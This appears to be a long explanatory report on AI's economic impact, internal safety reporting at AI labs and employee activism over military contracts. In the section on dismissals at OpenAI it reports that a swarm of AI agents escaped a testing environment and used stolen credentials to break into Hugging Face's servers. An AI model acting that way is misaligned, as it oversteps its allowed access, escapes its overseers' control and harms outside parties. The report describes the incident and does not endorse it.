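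It also means the effects can arrive suddenly. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. By November the best average had risen to 82 percent. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

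An engineer who sees a score rise from 65 to 82 is seeing real progress, but customers may hardly notice it yet. Epoch's test is small, though, and one research group's work is a narrow sample of the work people do.

### A calculation from tasks to the economy

Economists have a simple formula for getting from tasks to the whole economy:

**productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving**

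The gain is in total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. If tasks that make up 10 percent of the economy become 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 2 percent more with the same resources. This calculation multiplies the two percentages, following a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, estimates AI's effect on productivity over ten years. It starts from a study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, which implied that AI could help with 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by pay. Research on computer vision suggested that only 23 percent of those would be worth automating within the decade, which left 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with early writing and customer-support tools pointed to an average saving of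 27 percent in labour costs. Labour made up 53.5 percent of the cost of the affected work, so the total cost of that work would fall by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2022 and 2023. *AI Economics* (2026), an online explainer, separates the formula's four factors so that readers can change one at a time. The first row below uses Acemoglu's inputs, and the other rows are illustrations. Every row keeps labour's share of costs at 53.5 percent.

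| Tasks AI can help with | Share of those worth automating | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 40% | 50% | 27% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 80% | 50% | 12.8% | 1.2% |

AI staff know a good deal about the first column and something about the third. They know much less about the second, which depends on whether an insurer or a hospital finds it worthwhile to buy the model, connect it to old software and check its work. Raising the second column's figure from 23 to 50 percent more than doubles the resulting estimate.

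If people misjudge their own speed, the estimated gain will be wrong too. Someone who works three times as fast saves 67 percent of the time, which gives a gain of 3.5 percent when entered in the second row. Someone who produces 1.4 times as much value saves only 29 percent, which gives 1.5 percent. The estimates of three times the speed and 1.4 times the value come from the same METR survey.

The formula cannot produce the explosive growth that some people in the industry expect, whatever the inputs. If AI did every task and labour cost nothing, the gain would be 53.5 percent over ten years, or about 4.4 percent a year. The formula is a good approximation only for much smaller changes. It also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which critics of Acemoglu consider the most important effects. AI researchers often have these in mind when they call economists' forecasts too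 low. They may be right, but their best evidence is how quickly AI is taking over their own work, and few other industries resemble an AI laboratory.

### What Furman's estimates measure

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated in November that building data centres had raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. The second figure happens to be close to Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, but Furman estimated how much extra spending the AI boom had caused, while Acemoglu estimated how much more the economy could produce with AI's help.

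Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, so most of the extra spending added nothing to American output. Rising share prices then made households wealthier and more willing to spend.

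In this simulation, a data centre that never did any useful work would have raised GDP just as much, so an employee who cites the 0.6 percent as proof that AI makes workers more productive has misread it. Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". In the same article, he calculates that if the boom ended, losing both the construction and the stock market gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the following year.

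Furman's comments in July fit Acemoglu's question better. According to 冯, Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to US labour productivity since 2019. He expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5, far below the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley imagine. An extra percentage point a year adds up to about 10 percent over a decade, which falls between the last two rows of the table. The comparison is loose because output per worker also rises when firms buy more equipment.

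Other economists looking at the same public statistics disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve judge AI's effect on productivity to be small and its effects on the labour market to be small and mixed. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably has older causes. Mihov calculated that the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which then fell in 2026. By contrast, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that a productivity lift-off has begun, as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. He thinks productivity follows a J-curve, dipping while firms learn to use a new technology and rising once they have.

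If specialists can't agree on what has already happened, engineers and chief executives should be modest about predicting what comes next.

### Insiders, economists and skilled forecasters

In one survey, the median AI company employee predicted about the same US economic growth as the median economist. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the same questions to academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the US economy to grow by about 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predicted 2.0 percent over the medium run.

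The groups were small. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) counts 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 52 experts from AI companies and policy combined, so fewer than 52 participants were company insiders. The medians also don't show the views of the minority who expect dramatic economic effects.

The researchers also asked what would happen if AI progressed extremely fast before 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) lists the predictions for 2050 in that case: growth of 3.5 percent a year, only 55 percent of adults working or looking for work, and the richest tenth owning 80 percent of all wealth. So even those who accept the most aggressive assumptions about the technology expect growth well short of explosive. Nobody will know for years which group was most accurate.

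Two earlier comparisons do have results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also took part in the newer study, ran a tournament on long-term risks. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had badly underestimated AI, though the experts were closer. Across the tournament's near-term questions on all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

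The other comparison comes from METR's 2025 trial. Outside experts predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 38 to 39 percent, according to a METR summary on the website of the mathematics channel 3blue1brown. Knowing the work brought the developers' own guess of 24 percent closer to the truth, but they too expected a speed-up, and AI slowed them down. Neither comparison covers jobs or wages, and insiders' predictions about those are essentially untested.

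Insiders do see capabilities early. OpenAI's researchers could watch their agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks double between March and October 2026, before the company published the figures in November. Economists often have to work with measurements of tools that nobody uses any more. Acemoglu's calculation relied on OpenAI staff to estimate which tasks AI could help with.

An employee who reports that the next model handles 70 percent of an insurer's claims without correction offers evidence that few other people have. If the same employee then predicts how many clerks will be unemployed in 2028, managers can fairly ask where the number came from. The employee would be more persuasive if they gave the test results to a labour economist and asked for a range of estimates.

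### What companies let people see and publish

Economists outside the companies need data to judge economic impact, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that even a cooperative company may withhold important evidence. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions.

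Full access to the evidence would not have settled the matter, since according to METR much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it. Customer contracts and privacy rules may also keep most employees from seeing usage records. Companies publish some of what they know, for example in the Anthropic Economic Index, but they choose what to include.

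Money could bias the judgement of staff who do have access, though the direction isn't obvious. Employees who hold stock have a reason to believe in large productivity gains. A prediction that AI will replace millions of workers might alarm regulators, but it might also convince investors that the product is very valuable. A company has a clearer reason to avoid publishing careful evidence that its product is already hurting people.

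Some of OpenAI's economists apparently came to believe that this was happening there. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible economic harms (quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). The sources said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham's in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

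OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. According to Particle News's summary of the coverage, the company credited its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, with the expansion and defended the team's work as rigorous. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions to AI's problems as well as identify them. The team reports to the chief global affairs officer, whose department handles government relations.

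Both accounts can be true, because a team can publish more papers in total while its managers discourage the few that would embarrass the company. To tell whether that happened, outsiders would need a list of the studies the team started, including those it never published. The reporting line is a reasonable cause for concern either way, because an executive who has to persuade governments that AI is good for the economy has an interest in what the economists find.

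Cunningham now works at METR. His staff page there, *Tom Cunningham*, lists earlier research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT. He and four others wrote the February 2026 update in which METR told readers not to rely on its own new trial.

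## Raising a safety concern inside the company

Good evidence of a safety problem helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Most safety concerns at an AI company start as ordinary conversations, and many end there because a colleague fixes the problem. An employee needs a more careful procedure when the conversation doesn't resolve the concern, or when the people responsible don't want to hear about it.

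### From a worry to a report

Suppose that on 17 March an engineer notices that nobody has tested the latest version of a new model for help with biological weapons. The team ran that test on 3 March and then trained the model for two more weeks. The company plans to release the latest version on 24 March.

The engineer should first write down what happened, separately from what it might mean. Anyone can check in ten minutes whether the tested version is the one about to go on sale, whereas writing "We're rushing the safety tests" starts an argument about attitudes. The engineer should also write down what they don't know, such as whether the extra training made the model better at biology, and what would settle it, which here is a two-day repeat of the test.

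The engineer's next step is to find the rule or promise that applies, most likely in the company's frontier safety framework. If the framework requires a test of the final version, the engineer only has to show that the company hasn't done what it said it would, and no longer has to show better judgement than the manager.

The rule that was broken can also determine how the company handles the report. In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) treats an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct, which can lead to an investigation. It lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework (the company's frontier safety framework) as an "AI safety concern", which gets a review that is explicitly not a formal investigation. An employee should therefore include any evidence that a breach was deliberate and ask how the company has classified the report. The policy also covers new risks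 from a model's capabilities, so an employee can raise a concern even if no rule was broken.

The best person to tell is usually the most junior one who can fix the problem and has no reason to hide it. In the example, that is probably whoever runs the biological tests. If that person answers to a manager with a launch date to meet, the safety team is a better choice. OpenAI staff can also go to the Compliance team, directly or through an anonymous service called the Integrity Line. Compliance may then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. At Google, someone concerned about misconduct by the chief executive or another top executive can write to the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board.

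If only three people know which version the team tested, an anonymous report does very little to hide its author, and the recipient can't ask the author in person what a log file means. OpenAI's policy encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal channels because the concerns take so much context to evaluate. That reason is true, but this arrangement also suits managers best.

The engineer should record the manager's answer, whatever it is. A short message is enough: "You told me today that the team will repeat the test by 20 March, and that you'll decide about the launch when you see the result." This lets the manager correct any misunderstanding and makes the promise harder to forget. The record should stay on company systems. OpenAI treats taking its documents outside those systems as theft unless the law protects it, and treats using "non-approved communication channels" as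 misconduct. AIWI, a nonprofit that advises AI company staff on whistleblowing, recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). A lawyer can also say what an employee may safely keep.

When to escalate depends on the decision the engineer wants to affect. If a test takes two days and the launch is on 24 March, an answer on 23 March comes too late. Picking a date in advance, such as 20 March, helps because it is easy to find reasons to wait when the time comes. The engineer also has reason to escalate if the answer ignores the evidence.

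An employee who simply disagrees with a decision has a harder case. OpenAI's review covers whether the right people made the decision with enough information, so the employee can get a full hearing and still not change it. If the chief executive has seen the version numbers and launches anyway, a second report with the same facts will probably achieve little. The employee then has to accept the decision, find colleagues who share the concern, or take the concern to the board or outside the company.

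### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, after criticism of its non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid current or former employees to criticise the company. In January 2026 it replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which according to AIWI covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. Google DeepMind points to Google's public code of conduct and keeps its more detailed policies internal.

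The table fills some of the gaps with the companies' own answers to *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators | Employees, with fewer channels for contractors and former staff |
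| Anonymity | Integrity Line, which lets the company reply without learning who reported | Anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside service | Anonymous reporting with technical protection; anonymous letters to the Audit Committee |
| Retaliation | Banned, with penalties up to dismissal | Banned; survey answer also covers former staff and people who help a reporter | Banned; survey answer gives the same wider cover |
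| Duty to reply | Misconduct: aims to acknowledge in 2 business days and update within 30 days. Safety concerns: notice when the review ends | No deadline in its survey answers | Survey answer: acknowledgement in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 |

AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. By its count, the new version wholly or partly addresses eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations on the old one. AIWI especially praises the reply times, but the policy sets these only for reports of misconduct, so OpenAI would have no deadline for answering the engineer with an untested model.

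Google DeepMind's survey answer is stronger on this point. If the company misses a deadline for handling a report, the person who made it may take it to the company's leaders or to a regulator. But Google's public code contains no such deadlines, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word for them. Reporting routes can also change between versions of a policy. OpenAI said in the survey that staff could report to a board member or committee, but its 2026 policy doesn't list that route. AIWI also could find no way for an employee to appeal the outcome of a review.

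Former employees have less protection under OpenAI's policy, which mentions them only where European law requires it. This matters because people often feel free to describe a problem only after they have left.

The promises about retaliation are the hardest to judge from the text. OpenAI bans subtle forms, such as isolating someone who raised a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who wants to punish an employee is likely to describe the punishment as one of those, and the dispute then depends on the manager's real reason. AIWI also warns that employees usually cannot enforce a company policy in court, so legal protection has to come from statutes.

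AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research finding that people who had reported internally brought more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This is weak evidence, because most employees tell their employer before anyone else, so internal reporters would bring most of the cases even if reporting externally were just as risky.

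The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C minus. These grades cover company structure as well as whistleblowing, and they use evidence only up to early June. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Why people don't speak up

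In 2023, David Gray Widder, Derrick Zhen and colleagues published "It's about power", a study of what software engineers do when their work troubles them. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents, and let participants name their own concerns. These ranged from ordinary bugs to doubts about whether an entire industry should exist. Participants could often see a problem but couldn't get it fixed, because the company's incentives discouraged it or because they couldn't risk their jobs. The study predates most of today's AI industry, and many of its participants worked outside the big technology companies.

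The engineers in that study saw product managers, who decide what a product team builds and when, as the people they had to convince. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reports product managers' own views. It draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in technology, and a survey of 303 people in several countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. All the participants used generative AI at work or were building it into products.

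The managers mostly didn't think the decision was theirs. They described themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards that senior leaders set. They would review their own work or protect private data without being told to, but they needed their superiors' support to run audits or delay launches. They also held back because they were unsure what responsible AI required and felt that somebody else was responsible for it.

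Together, the two studies suggest how a concern can go unaddressed without anyone rejecting it. An engineer tells a product manager and feels that the right person now knows, while the manager assumes that someone more senior is dealing with it. A simple precaution is to ask the recipient in writing, "Is this your decision, and if not, whose is it?"

Smith and colleagues also found that leadership commitment and clear principles made some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely. They used logistic regression, which compares odds, so this probably doesn't mean that fourteen times as many managers followed those practices. If 30 percent of managers without committed leaders ran a particular check, multiplying the odds by fourteen would raise that to about 86 percent. That is still a very large difference, but it is based on managers' accounts of themselves and their companies,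 and committed leaders may also hire people who would have run the check anyway. Neither study focused on safety researchers at the leading AI companies, who have more specialised knowledge than most of these participants and, in many cases, far more money.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, two of whom had worked on that investigation.

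Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. Mikita Balesni had also helped with the investigation and was working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour. Jasmine Wang co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Wang had also coined "pacing", the term staff adopted in their petition to slow AI development.

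The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depended on. OpenAI later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a public statement of 9 October in which OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies" and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not said publicly which policies each broke, or how.

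The researchers deny acting outside their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes the three lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

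Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and IT didn't remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, so she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information for a September news article about a less monitorable model design, and say the article damaged their work. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

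Most of the letter is about the people still at the company. Korbak and colleagues said that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, nobody at OpenAI knew what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, but in mid-November OpenAI named METR one of its four embedded evaluators.

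More details emerged later in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. If the messages are gone, neither side can use them as evidence.

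On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the firing of three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire staff who share safety information. OpenAI appears not to have published a reply by early December.

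### Writing the rules before a dispute

OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation was without precedent and that the company was still working out its rules. Both could be sincere, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information but no settled rule for an employee whose job is to share some of it with an investigator. That possibility shows why the rules need to be written down before a dispute arises, but it doesn't establish whether any of the three broke a rule.

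Korbak could not have learned from OpenAI's reporting policy what he could send to METR. The policy protects people who go to an "outside authority", such as a regulator, the police or Congress, and METR is none of these. It lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct but doesn't specify who can authorise a disclosure to an evaluator or what the authorisation covers. Google's code goes slightly further by allowing staff to give confidential information to outsiders only as needed and under a non-disclosure agreement, sometimes after a security check. But it doesn't specify who decides what an evaluator needs.

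A usable rule would specify which employees may talk to each evaluator, what kinds of information they may share without asking, which messaging apps they may use, and whether messages may be set to disappear. It would also name someone to decide whether anything else may be shared, and set a deadline for the answer. When the evaluator is investigating the company, that person should not be an executive whose decisions are under examination. Staff also need to know what to do after an accidental disclosure, because an employee who expects to be fired for a mistake has a good reason to hide it.

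Such a rule would protect the company too. If OpenAI had a signed record of what Korbak could share, it could show its board where he had exceeded those limits, or he could show that he hadn't. Wang's dispute was about an inbox, so the useful document for her would have been a dated request to the IT department, not a record of what she could share.

### Signs that an internal channel is failing

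Delay is the easiest sign to see that a reporting channel is failing. If an employee raises a safety concern and receives only an acknowledgement before the launch, the channel has failed for that decision, however thorough the later reply. An average response time can hide this, so a company should count how many replies arrived before the decisions they concerned.

The content of the company's reply to a safety concern also matters. According to the House members' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to ship the models on time. That reply explains the hurry, but not why it was safe to proceed without better monitoring. One such reply may be an isolated lapse, but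 if most safety reports get a reply about the schedule, employees will reasonably stop sending them.

If a company receives 40 safety reports one year and eight the next, it may have fixed its problems, or its staff may have given up on reporting them. A confidential survey can help to distinguish the two by asking staff whether they saw something worrying and, if so, whether they reported it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's policy doesn't commit the company to publishing figures on reports or outcomes, or even to giving them to the board.

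Retaliation often appears after companies have stopped checking for it. OpenAI says it may check on some employees who reported concerns 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, which is too soon to catch a poor annual review or a missed promotion. It mentions these checks only for certain types of concern, such as harassment and discrimination, and doesn't list AI safety as an example. A better test would compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues over two years. The numbers would be small, so one bad outcome would prove little, but a board should want to know if half of the people who raised concerns had left.

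When an outside evaluator or a journalist finds a serious problem, the company should check whether anyone inside had already reported it. If someone had, the people who received the report didn't act on it, so a new hotline won't help. If nobody had, the company needs to find out whether its staff missed the problem or saw it and decided reporting it wasn't worth the risk.

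## Acting together through letters, refusals and unions

An employee who raises a concern properly and gets nowhere can look for colleagues who share it. Staff at AI companies have acted together over military contracts, layoffs and, in 2026, the speed of AI development itself. News reports usually measure these campaigns by the number of signatures, but a long list of names doesn't show that anything changed. Four questions are more useful:

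1. What did staff ask for?
2. What would agreeing have cost the company?
3. What did the company do?
4. Would it have done the same anyway?

The hardest question is whether the petition changed the decision, because nobody can know what would have happened without it. The best evidence is what managers were planning before staff objected. If managers wanted a contract and then gave it up, staff probably made the difference, but if they already agreed with the petition, it may have changed very little, however many people signed.

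### Project Maven

In 2017, Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The following April, employees wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 3,000 people had signed the letter when it became public. According to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*, the total reached 4,000, or nearly 5 percent of the staff of Google's parent, Alphabet. About a dozen employees resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

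Agreeing cost Google very little. The head of its cloud business told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, less than 0.01 percent of Alphabet's revenue that year. Leaked emails suggested that executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

Those emails are also the best reason to credit staff with Google's withdrawal from Maven. Executives wanted more of this work until employees objected, and no other obvious reason to stop appeared that spring. But staff ended only Google's part in the project. The Pentagon continued it with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the pledge against weapons work that it had made after the protest.

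### Project Nimbus

Google had more to lose over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that it and Amazon won in 2021 to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Biddle writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) that Nimbus provides Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools. Google has said that the contract isn't aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence.

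Staff at both companies called for an end to Nimbus in a 2021 open letter. Israeli officials had said the terms barred the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott. Google could leave Maven by letting the contract expire, but leaving Nimbus might have meant breaking an agreement with a government.

In April 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, for several hours, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and kept the contract. Organisers counted about 50 dismissals in all and said that some of those dismissed had only been bystanders. Google said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in the disruption.

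The dismissals may have affected far more than 50 people, since every other employee learned that protesting at work could get them fired. The sit-ins also gave Google a reason to fire people that had nothing to do with Israel. Letters hadn't ended the contract either, so we can't conclude that gentler tactics would have. But employees choosing a tactic have reason to consider that an employer can punish blocking an office much more easily than signing a letter.

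### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused. Staff at Google and OpenAI, which were also negotiating with the Pentagon, published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to stand together and refuse both uses.

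The Decoder's early count of the open letter's signers was nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on 27 February. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. The organisers worked for neither company. They let people sign anonymously, and about half had done so at the time of Engadget's report.

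The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Sharing their views was a sensible response, because if Google expects OpenAI to accept the Pentagon's terms, refusing them loses the business and protects nobody. But staff could reveal only their own views, and their chief executives would make the decision. Elon Musk's company xAI had also agreed to classified work that week, so the Pentagon would have had a supplier even if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

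Altman told OpenAI's staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI then signed a contract allowing the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thinks the contract seemed to rule out some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, though OpenAI had published only a small portion of it. Staff deserve some credit for Altman's partial retreat, but it is impossible to say how much because customers were complaining at the same time.

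Google staff tried again in April with a letter asking Pichai to keep the company's AI out of all classified defence work, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). More than 560 people had signed the letter when it came out on 27 April, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google signed its classified AI deal with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. that day, a source told Bloomberg for *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

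The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It describes them as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Bullock reads the deal as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use the government wants. The number of signers grew to about 1,000, and Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

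Employees of both companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the "supply chain risk" label. They signed in a personal capacity and did not need any executive's agreement.

### Why Google gave way in 2018 and not in 2026

Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers. She said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues hadn't heard of the Pentagon deal because Google never clearly told them. The 1,000 signers were about half a percent of Alphabet's staff.

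Even so, Google employees can still organise in large numbers. TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of them rallied at the company's headquarters in July 2026 and delivered a petition for job security with more than 4,500 signatures. They wanted Google to offer voluntary departures before any layoffs and to guarantee severance pay. The closed mailing lists didn't stop that campaign. Many employees probably heard about the Pentagon deal too late or cared more about their own jobs.

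Google also had more to lose by agreeing to its employees' demands than in 2018, when it gave up one small customer. By April 2026, it had seen the Pentagon order the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. It could also expect competitors to take any work it turned down, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. These risks probably mattered more than the number of signatures, and even 4,000 signatures might not have been enough.

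The campaign also came late. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, but Google was hours from signing by the time his colleagues' letter became public.

### Refusing the work

Employees can ask managers to stop a project by writing a letter, and can sometimes stop it themselves by refusing to work on it. In 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", which isolates secret data from other networks. Google needed one to compete for more sensitive military contracts, but it postponed the feature, according to press reports. Nine people could cause this delay because Google couldn't easily get their work elsewhere. Google has since built such a system.

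Sofia Liguori, the engineer in Biddle's article, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October, giving up a job she had once dreamed of. Her refusal was sincere, but it put almost no pressure on the military contract. She worked in a different field, so the Pentagon could still use Gemini, Google's main AI model, without her.

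General-purpose models make this kind of refusal much harder than it was in 2018, when an engineer could decline to build the air gap and carry on with other work. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading documents improves it for both hospitals and the Pentagon, and can't withhold that work from only one of them. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan worried about this, saying that "the things I've pushed to improve" might end up harming people. Such staff can stop working on the model altogether, which won't have much effect without a strike, or they can negotiate over how the company sells it. A union would help them do either.

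### Unions at Google and DeepMind

In early December 2026, about 1,200 employees at DeepMind's London office were preparing to vote on whether a union should negotiate for them. The union would win if more people voted yes than no (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). The organisers hoped that over half the office would take part.

The campaign became public in May. Computer Weekly reported that 98 percent of Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind had voted to unionise, though headlines attributed the figure to all of DeepMind's UK workers. People who have already joined a union usually want their employer to recognise it, so the result is very weak evidence of what their colleagues want. DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage.

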